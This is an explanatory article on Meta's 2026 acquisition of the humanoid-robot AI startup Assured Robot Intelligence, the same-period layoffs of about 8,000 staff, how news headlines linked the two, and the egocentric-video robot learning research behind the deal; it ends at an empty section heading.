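# Meta's purchase of Assured Robot Intelligence, its 8,000 job cuts and the competition to sell humanoid labor

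## The purchase of ARI and the Meta job cuts

Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI) was an American startup that developed artificial intelligence for humanoid robots. Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, bought it on May 1, 2026 and moved its staff of about 20 into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), Meta's AI research division. Eight days earlier, Meta had told its employees that it would lay off about a tenth of them, or roughly 8,000 people. Much of the press presented the two announcements together because Meta was cutting jobs while investing in machines that might someday do such work. Whether the announcements are related beyond their timing is harder to establish, and depends partly on details that short news items tend to leave out, including what ARI was and exactly what Meta announced on which day.

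Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) defines a humanoid robot as an autonomous machine meant to move and work in spaces made for people. The human shape is practical because stairs, shelves, door handles and hand tools already fit it. ARI worked on robot foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on varied data and can then adapt to control a robot in many tasks, whereas a conventional factory robot needs separate programming for each. It did not build the robots' bodies. *Meta Expands into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup* (Waters, 2026) mentions household work among ARI's intended tasks.

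### A company one year old

ARI was an independent company for about a year. Xiaolong Wang, one of its founders, wrote on the day of the sale that they had started it "one year ago". According to a Business Insider report relayed in humanoid.guide's *Meta humanoid robotics push deepens with ARI AI startup deal*, the venture capital firm AIX Ventures was the first institution to commit money when the company began in May 2025. ARI was based in San Diego, and its people worked there and in New York, the two cities where its founders held university posts.

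Lerrel Pinto, ARI's chief executive, is a computer scientist at New York University who works on robot learning. *Guest Speaker Lerrel Pinto* (2026), the Bloustein School's notice of a talk he gave at Rutgers University that February, describes the field as getting robots to generalize and adapt in a messy world. ARI was his second robotics company. He had earlier co-founded Fauna Robotics, which makes small humanoid robots, and left it in 2025. Amazon bought Fauna in March 2026, within about two months of Meta's purchase of ARI.

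Wang earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and joined the University of California, San Diego in 2020, where he is now an associate professor. He has also worked as a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia. UC San Diego's *Faculty Profiles* list a Facebook Fellowship and joint work with Facebook AI Research, both from before Facebook renamed itself Meta.

Wang's research group in San Diego had published work on controlling humanoid robots before ARI existed. Xuxin Cheng's personal page, dating from the first year of a doctorate under Wang, lists two papers they co-wrote on whole-body control, the coordination of a robot's legs, trunk, arms and hands as one system.

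Two more of their joint papers deal with teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, either to do a job or to record the movements as training data for an AI model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026) describes a teleoperation system that Wang presented in 2025. The operator wears a virtual reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, which turn with the operator's head. Wang's experience with the method lends some weight to his later view that teleoperation alone would not produce a general-purpose robot.

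ARI made very little information public. SiliconANGLE found that its website was a single page with no information about the software. Nick Crance, a partner at AIX, told Business Insider that ARI concentrated on high-precision dexterity and manipulation, meaning grasping, moving and using objects. Wang cited "deep customer engagements and real-world deployments" in the announcement, but the passages quoted in the press don't include any customer names or the number of robots. Outsiders could judge the founders by their published research but had no comparable way to judge ARI's own models.

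ARI's finances are just as obscure. In *Assured Robot Intelligence Joins Meta*, Chowdhry names AIX as the leader of the syndicate that backed ARI but gives no amount. AIX Ventures' *FAQs* describe it as a seed-stage firm, which supplies some of the first outside money a company raises, often before the company has much to sell. AIX requires that AI be a core component of a startup's main product and counts robotics among its fields. It usually writes checks of $1 million to $5 million and reserves more money for later rounds. It launched with a first fund of $50 million and a group of investing partners who are AI practitioners, including the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. If AIX kept to its usual range, its first check to ARI was small by the standards of the AI industry, but the size of the whole round is still unclear because other members of the syndicate may have put in more.

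Startup databases supply the missing numbers, but not reliably. Fundbat's *Assured Robot Intelligence*, for instance, lists a founding date of April 2025, headquarters in San Francisco and total funding of $63 million. The reports that draw on Wang, AIX and Meta put the company in San Diego and give no funding total, so the $63 million is best left aside.

### From the April memo to the May dismissals

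Before Meta announced the layoffs, Reuters was the first to report that the company was planning to reduce its workforce, and employees had been worrying about their jobs for much of the year (Wagner and Ford, 2026, *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending*). Meta had already laid off about 700 people in a separate, smaller round in April in connection with Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*).

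On April 23, Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, confirmed the plan in a memo to staff, which Business Today's *'Letting go of meaningful contributors'* (2026) prints in full. Meta would lay off "around 10% of the company" on May 20 and close about 6,000 open roles. Gale wrote that she would normally have waited until more details were settled, but the plan had leaked. She said the cuts were meant to make Meta more efficient and to "offset the other investments we're making", which she didn't name. Wagner and Ford think she meant spending on AI, which is the natural reading in a year of record data center construction.

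The press calculated the figure of 8,000, which does not appear in the memo. Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March, and a tenth of that is about 7,800. Nobody held the 6,000 open roles, which Meta had intended to fill. The two numbers therefore add up to 14,000 fewer positions than Meta had planned for, but not to 14,000 people out of work.

Those dismissed in the United States were to receive 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for every year at the company. Meta also promised to cover health insurance for them and their families for 18 months. Employees dismissed elsewhere would get similar packages that varied by country. Meta did not tell employees on April 23 who would be dismissed, and Gale acknowledged that the announcement left the entire staff with nearly a month of uncertainty.

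On the same day, Microsoft, which was also spending heavily on data centers, offered voluntary buyouts to about 7% of its American employees.

Six days later, on April 29, Meta (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $56.3 billion, a third more than a year earlier, and an operating profit of $22.9 billion. It also raised its forecast of capital expenditure for 2026 from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. A company deducts it from profit over the years it uses the asset. If a company spreads the cost of a $10 billion building evenly over 20 years, each year's profit falls by $500 million. Ordinary wages, by contrast, mostly reduce profit in the year the company pays them.

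The new range was very large even by Meta's recent habits. Ruwitch noted that $135 billion, the top of the earlier forecast, was already almost double what the company had spent in 2025. Meta attributed the increase mainly to higher prices for components and, to a lesser extent, to additional data center costs. Robots do not come up anywhere in the release. Nor did Meta lower its forecast of total expenses for the year, which stayed at $162–169 billion although the layoffs were by then public. (The capex range has since narrowed from below. AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*, a summary of the third-quarter results, puts it at $135–145 billion.)

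The purchase of ARI closed on Friday, May 1, a Meta spokesperson told Bloomberg, whose *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) broke the news. All of ARI's staff moved to Meta, including Pinto and Wang. They joined MSL, where they were to work closely with Meta Robotics Studio, a team formed in 2025 to develop the technology underlying humanoid robots. Meta said it wanted the team's knowledge of robot control and self-learning for a robotics effort that aims at least partly to supply other manufacturers. Waters concludes that Meta was buying talent and expertise more than a finished product, and little in the public record contradicts this. Meta had announced neither a humanoid robot for consumers nor a date for one.

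Meta did not disclose the price at the time, and both Meta and AIX declined to comment on the size of the deal when Business Insider asked. Without the price, nobody can compare the cost of ARI with the savings from the layoffs, or tell whether Meta paid mainly for software or for 20 specialists.

Whatever Meta paid for ARI was not part of the $125–145 billion in capex, and the $10 billion increase of April 29 was not for buying robot companies. Meta counts as capex its purchases of property and equipment and its principal payments on finance leases, which are long leases that work much like loans. It reports the cash it spends on acquiring other businesses on a separate line, which came to $372 million in the first quarter, before the ARI deal closed.

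The dates also don't show whether Meta began talking to ARI before or after it settled on the layoffs. A closing date marks only the end of a negotiation, and the public announcements didn't include when this one began. The eight days between April 23 and May 1 separate the two announcements, and a leak had brought the first of them forward.

Gale wrote to the staff again on Monday, May 18. Meta was moving 7,000 employees into new AI-related work. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) quotes her as saying that many departments would adopt a "flatter" structure with "smaller teams". Some transfers had already happened, and others would come on the same day as the layoffs. Together, the layoffs and transfers affected about 20% of the workforce, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026).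 The company was also eliminating managerial positions.

The reorganization that accompanied the job cuts was meant to automate work, but humanoid robots have no evident part in it. Reuters names four groups that the 7,000 were to join. Applied AI Engineering and the Agent Transformation Accelerator were to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instruction, to take on tasks then done by Meta's own staff. Central Analytics was to measure productivity and the agents' progress. These three groups concern office work and software. Gale promised details of the fourth, Enterprise Solutions, for later. Reuters describes the reorganization as part of an overhaul meant to put AI agents at the center of both Meta's products and its internal work.

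Meta began the dismissals on Wednesday, May 20. It emailed employees in Singapore first, at 4 a.m. local time, and then those in Britain, the United States and other countries as morning came there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Gale had told employees to work from home, so the offices were mostly empty. Meta planned to dismiss about 400 people for every one who had joined from ARI less than three weeks earlier. Reuters had already reported that the company intended further deep cuts later in the year.

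## How news coverage linked the purchase to the job cuts

Bloomberg published the first report of the ARI deal at 4:56 p.m. UTC on May 1, 2026. Its headline and opening paragraphs describe the purchase of a robotics startup and don't mention the layoffs. Within a day, several other outlets ran headlines that paired the purchase with Meta's job cuts. Nothing that emerged about ARI in the meantime concerned the layoffs. Editors had combined Bloomberg's news with other material, some of it older than the deal.

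### Where each part of the story began

Journalists were already blaming AI for the job cuts before Meta's purchase of ARI was public. Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026), published on April 23, the day of the layoff memo, described the cuts as a sign that soaring AI costs are pressing even the biggest technology companies to shed jobs to protect their profit margins. Axios pointed to Meta's January forecast that its capital spending would grow by at least 60% in 2026, partly to support MSL. ARI's staff later joined MSL, so the robotics team and the spending have an organizational connection, but Axios could not have been referring to ARI.

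Reporters could also cite Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rather than rely on their own inference. He spoke to employees at an internal meeting on Thursday, April 30, and The Wall Street Journal reported on a recording of it. Outlook Business' *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Firm as $145bn Capex, 8,000 Job Cuts Loom* relays the remarks that shaped later coverage. Zuckerberg named computing infrastructure and "people-oriented things" as the main costs and concluded that Meta needed to "take down the size of the company somewhat". He didn't mention ARI or robots in the quoted remarks, but the meeting took place one day before Bloomberg's report, so anyone writing about Meta that weekend could use both.

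A Meta spokesperson confirmed the deal to Bloomberg, and much of the other coverage relies on Bloomberg's report. Nayar (2026) credited Bloomberg about three hours later in *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company To Fast-track Humanoid Robot Development*, published on Stocktwits, a site for small investors. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push* lists Bloomberg as a source together with Wang's post on X. So does index.vn, in a close rewrite of a Business Insider report. Meta also confirmed the purchase to The Wall Street Journal, according to Waters, and Business Insider got confirmation from both Meta and AIX.

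All of these confirmations came from people with a stake in the deal, and news outlets also repeated Meta's flattering description of ARI as a company "at the frontier of robotic intelligence." Bloomberg and Business Insider attribute the description to Meta, but Outlook Business attributes it to ARI, a small error that hides the fact that Meta was praising its own purchase.

The list of competitors probably also spread from Bloomberg. Nayar credits Bloomberg with the point that Amazon had bought Fauna Robotics to help its own humanoid program. Nayar's report, The Decoder's and Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup to bolster its physical AI* (2026) all name Tesla, Google and Amazon. Business Insider instead named Physical Intelligence, Generalist AI and Genesis AI, according to humanoid.guide's summary. These startups develop software for robots and can leave the hardware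 to others. Comparing ARI with Tesla, which builds its own humanoid, makes it look like Meta's way into manufacturing humanoid workers. ARI looks like another software laboratory when compared with Physical Intelligence, and this is closer to what the public knows about it.

The phrase "high-value labor markets" comes from ARI's one-page website. Nayar reports, with the website as the stated source, that ARI was building AI to let robots address "critical challenges" in such markets. Engadget gave the words far more prominence. Its text, which circulates in an anonymous repost, diyhaven858.wasmer.app's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Startup As It Makes The Push Into Humanoid*, has them in the very first sentence and doesn't mention the website. The sentence is also ambiguous. Meta has purchased a startup "that's building artificial intelligence for robots in order to" address those challenges,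 and the purpose can belong to ARI's work or to Meta's purchase. On the second reading Meta bought ARI to enter labor markets, an aim that the press never quoted Meta as stating. (The same text lists Xuxin Cheng, who studied for a doctorate under Wang, as a third co-founder. Most reports name only Wang and Pinto.)

### How the reports combined the parts

Mint, an Indian business newspaper, was among the first to link the purchase and the layoffs in a headline. Kumar quotes that headline in *Meta Humanoid Robot acquisition amid 8,000 job cuts* and dates it to May 1. On May 2, TelecomLive published *Meta buys humanoid robot startup Assured Robot Intelligence as 8,000 job cuts* (2026), and the news app Inshorts ran a short item by Mishra (2026), *Meta buys 1-yr-old robotics startup days after announcing job cuts*.

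Some of the other reports are undated, but their contents suggest roughly when they were published. Jain, in *Meta Acquires AI Startup Assured Robot Intelligence Amid 8,000 Job Cuts*, gives Meta's share price at the end of "this week", which suggests the weekend after the deal. *While Meta lays off employees, Mark Zuckerberg falls in love with robots*, from the English edition of the Italian business magazine StartMag, may have appeared after the first week, since the exact number of layoffs was only a few days away when it was written. Not every report linked the purchase to the job cuts. eWeek's *Meta Buys Robotics Startup ARI in Push Toward ‘Physical AGI’* (2026), published on May 4, did not mention the cuts, although they had been public for eleven days.

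The table below compares a sample of fifteen reports found through a search. The sample is incomplete and leaves out TechCrunch, for example. For Engadget and Business Insider, the table uses versions that other sites reposted or retold. For Mint, it uses only the headline that Kumar quotes.

| Outlet | Date | Headline | Job cuts | Rivals named | Labor-market phrase or AIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
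| Mint, quoted by Kumar | May 1 | Meta acquires humanoid robot startup Assured Robot Intelligence weeks after announcing 8,000 layoffs | Headline | – | – |
| Inshorts (Mishra) | May 2 | Meta buys 1-yr-old robotics startup days after announcing job cuts | Headline and body | None | Neither |
| TelecomLive | May 2 | Meta buys humanoid robot startup Assured Robot Intelligence as 8,000 job cuts loom | Headline and body | None in opening | Neither in opening |
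| Outlook Business | Undated | Meta Acquires Robotics AI Firm as $145bn Capex, 8,000 Job Cuts Loom | Headline and body | None | Neither |
| Analytics Insight (Jain) | Undated | Meta Acquires AI Startup Assured Robot Intelligence Amid 8,000 Job Cuts | Headline and body | Tesla, Amazon, Google | Neither |
| Start Magazine (StartMag) | Undated | While Meta lays off employees, Mark Zuckerberg falls in love with robots | Headline and body | Amazon | Neither |
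| Quartz | May 1 | Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup to bolster its physical AI push | Body only | Tesla, Google, Amazon | Neither |
| Bloomberg | May 1 | Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech | Not in headline or opening | Amazon, according to Nayar | Neither in opening |
| Stocktwits (Nayar) | May 1 | Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company To Fast-track Humanoid Robot Development: Report | No | Tesla, Google, Amazon | Phrase |
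| SiliconANGLE | May 1 | Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence | No | Amazon | Neither |
| Engadget, reposted by diyhaven858.wasmer.app | Undated | Meta Acquires Robotics AI Startup As It Makes The Push Into Humanoid Machines | No | Amazon, Tesla | Phrase |
| Business Insider, retold by humanoid.guide | Undated | Meta humanoid robotics push deepens with ARI AI startup deal (humanoid.guide's headline) | No | Physical Intelligence, Generalist AI, Genesis AI | AIX |
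| The Decoder | Undated | Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push | No | Tesla, Google, Amazon | Neither |
| eWeek | May 4 | Meta Buys Robotics Startup ARI in Push Toward ‘Physical AGI’ | No | Tesla, Amazon | Neither |
| Campus Technology (Waters) | May 6 | Meta Expands into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup | No | Amazon | Neither |

Six of the fifteen headlines pair the purchase with the job cuts, and about half of the outlets left the layoffs out altogether. Headline mentions of the layoffs varied more by country than by date. Five of the six came from Indian outlets and one from an Italian outlet, while none of the American outlets put the layoffs in a headline. The sample is too small to establish a national difference in news judgment, especially as some of the Indian reports seem to be related.

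The reports show fairly clear signs of a common source. The TelecomLive and Outlook Business headlines both end by saying that the job cuts "loom", and both reports introduce ARI in almost the same words. Outlook Business and Jain give the same closing share price of $608.75. Kumar and Outlook Business both report a fall of 9.4% over five days, which Outlook Business counts from Meta's earnings release on Wednesday, April 29. Only two trading days were left in that week after the release, so the five days must be the full trading week that ended on Friday. The six headlines therefore probably reflect fewer than six independent decisions to link the deal to the layoffs.

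None of these reports appears to combine the deal, the layoffs and the labor-market phrase, the combination that would most strongly suggest Meta was replacing laid-off employees with robots. Nayar and Engadget include the phrase but not the layoffs, while Outlook Business, Jain, Kumar and StartMag discuss the layoffs without the phrase. A reader could still see both in different reports on the same day and make the connection themselves.

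### Words for timing and words for cause

Mint's "weeks after" and Mishra's "days after" describe only timing, and would be true even if the people who planned the layoffs had never heard of ARI. Mishra's phrase is more exact, since the gap was eight days. "Amid", in Jain's and Kumar's headlines, is looser still and means only that one thing happened while another was going on. A reader may reasonably wonder why an editor chose that background out of everything else happening at Meta, but evidence about Meta's motives could not refute the headline.

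"As" is harder to classify because it can mean "while" or "because". Quartz reports that Meta is cutting a tenth of its staff "as it shifts resources to these new priorities", after a passage on AI and "physical computing". Most readers would probably take "as" to mean "because" here, since shifting resources normally means taking them from somewhere.

Other passages explicitly present AI spending as a cause of the job cuts. TelecomLive reports that Zuckerberg acknowledges his bet on AI is "directly contributing to mass layoffs", and Outlook Business reports that he told employees AI investment was "directly linked" to the reduction. Both attribute the claim to Zuckerberg, which is better practice than asserting it themselves, and the recording gives them good grounds for doing so. But the journalists added the word "directly", which isn't in the remarks that Outlook Business quotes. In those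 remarks, Zuckerberg moves from the company's main costs to its size. Jain drops the attribution in a subheading, "High Spending Triggers Layoffs".

Even this subheading concerns spending on AI in general, which the recording supports much better than any claim about ARI. The coverage links the robots to the layoffs through sentence structure. TelecomLive opens by saying that Meta has bought ARI "as" Zuckerberg accelerates a bet on AI that is contributing to layoffs. The sentence presents the bet as a cause of the layoffs but connects the purchase to the bet only by timing. A reader could conclude that buying ARI contributed to the layoffs, though the sentence doesn't quite say so. Kumar similarly opens by saying that the deal "comes as" Zuckerberg links AI investment to job cuts.

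Jain goes further, describing Meta's plan to supply a platform for the robotics industry and then writing that Meta raised its capex forecast "to fund these goals". Meta had attributed the increase to component prices and data centers. The article ends by saying that humanoid robots have a "central role" in Meta's future and that the 8,000 workers "will pay the price for that vision". It treats the purchase of a company with about 20 employees as representative of Meta's whole AI budget. eWeek, which doesn't mention the layoffs, makes a related mistake by claiming that much of the forecast spending is moving from the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality project, to physical AI. Exaggerating the robots' share of the budget also makes the deal sound more important, so it suits enthusiastic articles as well as those critical of the job cuts.

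The reports also differ over how AI is supposed to lead to layoffs. Outlook Business reports that Meta is cutting staff to offset higher computing costs. Jain and Kumar add that AI lets smaller teams do the same work, and Jain reports Zuckerberg as saying that a job for 100 people might now need only 10. StartMag reports both ideas as suspicions held by "many", along with the complaint that employees have to train the AI that may take over their work. Neither explanation depends on robots, and a company could cut staff to pay for computing even if its AI did no useful work.

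### What headlines do to readers

Researchers who study the news call this kind of selection framing. Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, gave the most widely used definition in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993). In it, framing means selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable and easier to remember, in order to promote a particular way of understanding the matter. Writers can use frames to define a problem, diagnose its causes, make moral judgments and suggest remedies, and may do several of these or none in a single sentence. Leaving out a detail can matter as much as including it.

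Jain's article presents the loss of livelihoods as the problem and Meta's spending as the cause, and it judges that workers are suffering for someone else's ambition. It proposes no remedy. Bloomberg's opening describes a company that is pursuing a technology and has hired people who understand it, and presents no problem to solve. SiliconANGLE focuses on what the purchase could mean for Meta's products. It suggests that Meta may want people to control robots remotely through its smart glasses and wristband, which would still require a human operator. Each writer chose whether to include the layoffs, and none had to invent anything about the deal to tell such a different story.

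Entman also distinguished the frame in a text from the frame in a reader's mind. Because readers bring their own beliefs, they may ignore a connection that a journalist suggests or see one that the journalist didn't intend. Researchers therefore need an experiment to find out how a headline affects readers.

In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues gave participants news articles and varied only the headline. One version matched the article's main point, and the other stressed a secondary point that was also in the text. One factual article, for instance, reported a small rise in burglaries over the past year and a much larger fall over the past decade, and its headline could stress either. Other articles were opinion pieces, such as one on genetically modified food that contained both an expert's reassurance and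 a less qualified person's worries. Participants then answered questions that tested what they remembered and what they inferred.

The effect depended on the kind of article. With factual articles, a misleading headline made people remember the details less well but did not change their inferences. They expected burglaries to fall whichever headline they had seen. With opinion pieces, the headline changed the inferences too. People who had seen the alarming headline about modified food expected more harm to public health than the article gave them reason to. The researchers explain that a headline influences how people interpret the text below it, and that readers then struggle to correct their first impression even when the article contradicts it.

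The experiment by Ecker and colleagues gives some reason for concern about the phrase "amid 8,000 job cuts", but it doesn't apply directly. It shows that a headline can mislead without containing a false statement, and that reading the full article doesn't always correct the misunderstanding. The headlines changed people's inferences in opinion pieces, and the coverage of ARI also mixes fact with opinion, most obviously in Jain's closing paragraphs. But Ecker and colleagues varied which part of an article the headline stressed. They didn't test whether placing two true events side by side leads people to infer that one caused the other. In several of the ARI reports, the headline is also more cautious than the text below it, the reverse of the situation in the experiment. In Jain's report, for example, the headline links the two events only in time, and the causal claim appears in the text.

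A direct test of the headlines' effect on readers would be easy to design. Researchers could show Bloomberg's headline to one randomly chosen group and Mint's to another, then ask both why Meta was dismissing people and what it wanted robots for. Without such a test, comparing the headlines shows which connections journalists offered, but little about how many readers accepted them and nothing about editors' motives. A measurable effect on readers wouldn't prove the coverage wrong, because a headline can lead people to a true conclusion. Determining whether Meta's spending on AI and robots led to the job cuts would require examining the company's accounts and plans.

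The coverage contains three accounts of the deal. Meta presents it as the hiring of a research team whose work on robot control will go into technology that other manufacturers can use. Critics see a profitable company dismissing thousands of people while it pays for AI that may do their work, with humanoid robots as the next step. Investors and rival companies see human labor as a market that capable robots could enter, and to them ARI's phrase about "high-value labor markets" is an ordinary description of a business opportunity. These accounts are largely compatible, since Meta could have bought ARI for its researchers and still hope to profit from robots that replace workers. They differ on whether the savings from the layoffs paid for robotics or for data centers, and on whether AI was already doing the work of the people Meta dismissed. They also depend on how much paid work humanoid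 robots can do, what that work costs compared with human wages, and whether the jobs robots could do resemble the ones Meta cut.

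## Meta's account: a research team for a robot software platform

Meta's robotics program is older than ARI. PYMNTS's *Meta Acquires ARI to Fuel Humanoid Robot Push* cites reports from February 2025 that Meta planned to design its own humanoid hardware, with a focus on household chores, and to develop AI, sensors and software that other manufacturers could use. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote in an internal memo that year that the effort belonged to a new group within Reality Labs and would aim at "maximizing Llama's platform capabilities", as quoted in EconoTimes' *The Information Reports Meta Built a Humanoid Prototype With Fourier* (2026). Llama was then Meta's main family of AI models. ARI received its first institutional funding about three months after the February reports, and Meta announced the layoffs eleven months after that.

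This order of events is the best evidence for Meta's side. Meta had been planning humanoid robots for more than a year, so it had a reason to hire robotics researchers apart from the job cuts. The purchase brought in about 20 specialists in robot control and dexterity, which is also consistent with hiring for research. Meta told Bloomberg that ARI's technology was meant to help robots "understand, predict and adapt to human behaviors in complex and dynamic environments". A robot needs that ability to work around people, but a robot that replaced a hotel cleaner would need it too.

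ARI's goal was "physical AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can handle about as wide a range of mental tasks as a person, and Wang wanted the same breadth in physical tasks. In the post that Waters quotes, Wang explained the sale by saying that working with customers had convinced ARI it needed to train "a truly general-purpose physical agent", and that Meta had the key components for doing so. Chowdhry takes those components to mean infrastructure that an independent startup could not have assembled. Small AI companies often sell themselves for this reason. ARI's need for infrastructure also qualifies the claim that the purchase had nothing to do with the spending behind the layoffs, since the former ARI team presumably trains its models on the computers Meta is buying. But Meta would have needed almost all of those computers without ARI, whose 20 researchers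 account for a tiny part of the demand.

The strongest, though narrow, point in this account is that Meta did not dismiss 8,000 people to pay for ARI or to make room for its robots. The research might still eventually replace workers, and Wang's reference to a "massive opportunity" suggests that ARI's founders had in mind work that people are now paid to do.

### Software for other companies' robots

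Bosworth made the technical argument for the program in a September 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Heath. He said that hardware is difficult but software is the bottleneck. Humanoid robots could already run and do flips, but one that tried to pick up a glass of water was likely to crush the glass or spill the water.

Walking is easier to simulate than handling objects because a floor is hard and flat and behaves the same way at every step. Engineers can therefore let a robot practice millions of steps on a computer. A hand has to deal with things that bend, slip or break, and adjust its grip within a fraction of a second, often while the fingers hide the object from the robot's cameras. Bosworth therefore treated the dexterous hand as the first problem to solve, and MSL was to help with a "world model", which predicts what will happen if the robot makes a given movement. A robot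 with a good world model can compare several possible movements before making one.

Meta had published a model of this kind in June 2025. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on more than a million hours of internet video, most of which had nothing to do with robots, and then on fewer than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. From the recordings, the model learned how the arm's movements change the camera image. The researchers then gave it a picture of the desired result. The model predicted the outcomes of many possible movements, and the arm made the one whose predicted outcome came closest to the picture. In laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, the arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. The tasks were simple and the arms had two-finger grippers, but the result gave Meta some reason to think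 that training on video could replace much of the practice on robots.

According to The Decoder, Meta plans to license its humanoid technology to other companies, much as Google develops the Android operating system that many manufacturers install on their phones. Mashdigi's *Meta's Reality Labs seems to be working with China's Unitree Robotics* gives a similar account from unnamed sources, and adds that Meta was in early talks with two robot makers, Unitree in China and Figure AI in California. The first tasks were to include folding clothes, serving water and loading dishwashers. Meta has an obvious motive for owning a platform, because its apps reach most people through phones whose operating systems belong to Apple and Google.

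Meta's plan is hard because humanoids differ from one another more than Android phones do. Phones vary in size and speed, but nearly all of them have a touchscreen, a camera and a similar processor, so an app can ignore most of the differences. Two humanoids may have different numbers of joints, arms of different lengths and motors of different strength. A control model trained to lift a pan with one robot's hand may drop it with another's. Meta would have to make its software adapt to each licensee's machine, or persuade the licensees to build similar machines. Its work on its own hardware could help with the latter, because a reference design would give manufacturers something to copy.

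Meta splits responsibility for this work between MSL and Reality Labs, which index.vn describes as separate divisions increasingly linked by AI hardware and robotics. The robotics group began in Reality Labs, which also develops Meta's camera glasses, while the former ARI staff belong to MSL. The glasses are relevant to robotics because of how Wang thinks robots should learn.

### Learning from human experience

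Wang wrote that progress would come from "learning directly from human experience, not teleoperation alone". Teleoperation produces excellent training data because it records the exact commands that moved the robot, but it is slow and expensive. Each operator needs a robot, and an hour of work yields at most an hour of data, usually from a laboratory or a specially prepared room. People cook, clean and repair things all day without recording any of it. The bet is that a developer can turn recordings of these ordinary activities into training data for robots, a process that involves five steps.

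The developer first records people from their own viewpoint, with a camera worn on the head or built into glasses. The footage captures roughly what a camera in a humanoid's head would, including the hands and whatever they are holding.

Software then recovers the movement from the video. It has to estimate where the hands are relative to the camera and where the camera is in the room, because a hand can seem to move when only the head has turned. If a fingertip is at *p* relative to the camera, and the camera has orientation *R* and position *t*, the fingertip's position in the room is *Rp* + *t*. An error in tracking the head therefore causes an error in the estimated position of every finger. For whole-body control, the software must also estimate how the legs and trunk move, though they barely appear in video from a pair of glasses.

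In the third step, called retargeting, the developer translates the human movement into movements of the robot's joints. One common way is to pick several points on the human hand, such as the wrist and fingertips, and search within the joints' limits for the angles that bring the matching points on the robot as close to them as possible. The software minimizes the sum of ‖*f*ᵢ(*q*) − *x*ᵢ‖² over all the points, where *q* is the set of joint angles, *x*ᵢ is the position of the person's *i*-th point, and *f*ᵢ(*q*) is the position of the matching point on the robot.

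The fourth step is to train a control model on the results. The model predicts the next movement from what the camera saw at a given moment, and training adjusts it until its predictions resemble what the person did. Researchers call this imitation learning.

Finally, the developer corrects the model on the real machine, often with a few teleoperated demonstrations. This step is needed because small mistakes add up. A robot that gets each movement right 99% of the time will complete a sequence of 50 movements only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent and it can't recover from them. A mistake such as knocking over a cup also puts the robot in a situation that the human recordings may not contain, because people rarely make that mistake.

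### Results from the founders' laboratories

The founders' university groups had tested several parts of this method before Meta bought ARI. *EgoZero* (Liu, Adeniji, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included Pinto, went furthest in doing without robot data. People wore Project Aria glasses, which Meta makes for researchers, and recorded themselves doing seven household tasks for about 20 minutes each. The researchers reduced the recordings to 3D points marking the positions of the hand and the objects. These points don't show what the hand looks like, so a model trained on them can also control a robot gripper. The team then ran the trained models on a robot arm that had supplied no training data, and it succeeded in 70% of attempts on average.

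This is a strong result for 20 minutes of recording per task. It also fits Meta's account unusually well. Pinto was already using Meta's glasses to teach robots in May 2025, the month AIX invested in ARI, and another co-author, Pieter Abbeel, was an investing partner at AIX. But the robot was a fixed arm with a two-finger gripper. It had no legs to balance on and far fewer finger joints to coordinate than a humanoid's hand, and it failed in almost a third of its attempts at tasks the researchers had specifically trained it to do.

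Wang's group used a more humanlike robot and more robot data in *EgoVLA* (Yang, Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into movements, on videos that people had recorded from their own viewpoint. The model learned to predict the motion of human wrists and hands, and retargeting converted those predictions into robot movements. The researchers then refined the model with a few robot demonstrations of the tasks it was to perform. It did clearly better than other methods on two-handed tasks for a simulated humanoid, and further tests showed that the human videos were responsible for part of the improvement. Because the comparison took place in simulation, it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real objects. Human video reduced the need for robot data but didn't remove it,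 which supports the word "alone" in Wang's statement about teleoperation.

A humanoid also has to stay upright while using its hands. If it copies the joint angles of a person bending down, it may fall over, because its weight is distributed differently. Li, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), again including Wang, addressed this problem in *AMO* (Adaptive Motion Optimization). They computed movements that a particular robot could make without losing its balance, then used them to train a controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Given a target for the hands and trunk, the controller calculates how the legs and waist must move to support it. On a Unitree G1, a small humanoid with 29 joints, it kept the robot steadier than earlier controllers did and let it reach farther, for instance to pick things up from the ground. The team also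 used the controller to collect demonstrations and then had the robot carry out tasks by itself.

These were separate projects with different robots and tests, and combining them is itself a research problem. Neither of the two laboratories described here has published a result in which a humanoid learns household work mainly from data recorded with glasses and does it reliably in strangers' homes. The acquisition gave Meta people who had worked on the parts of such a system.

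### What a camera cannot record

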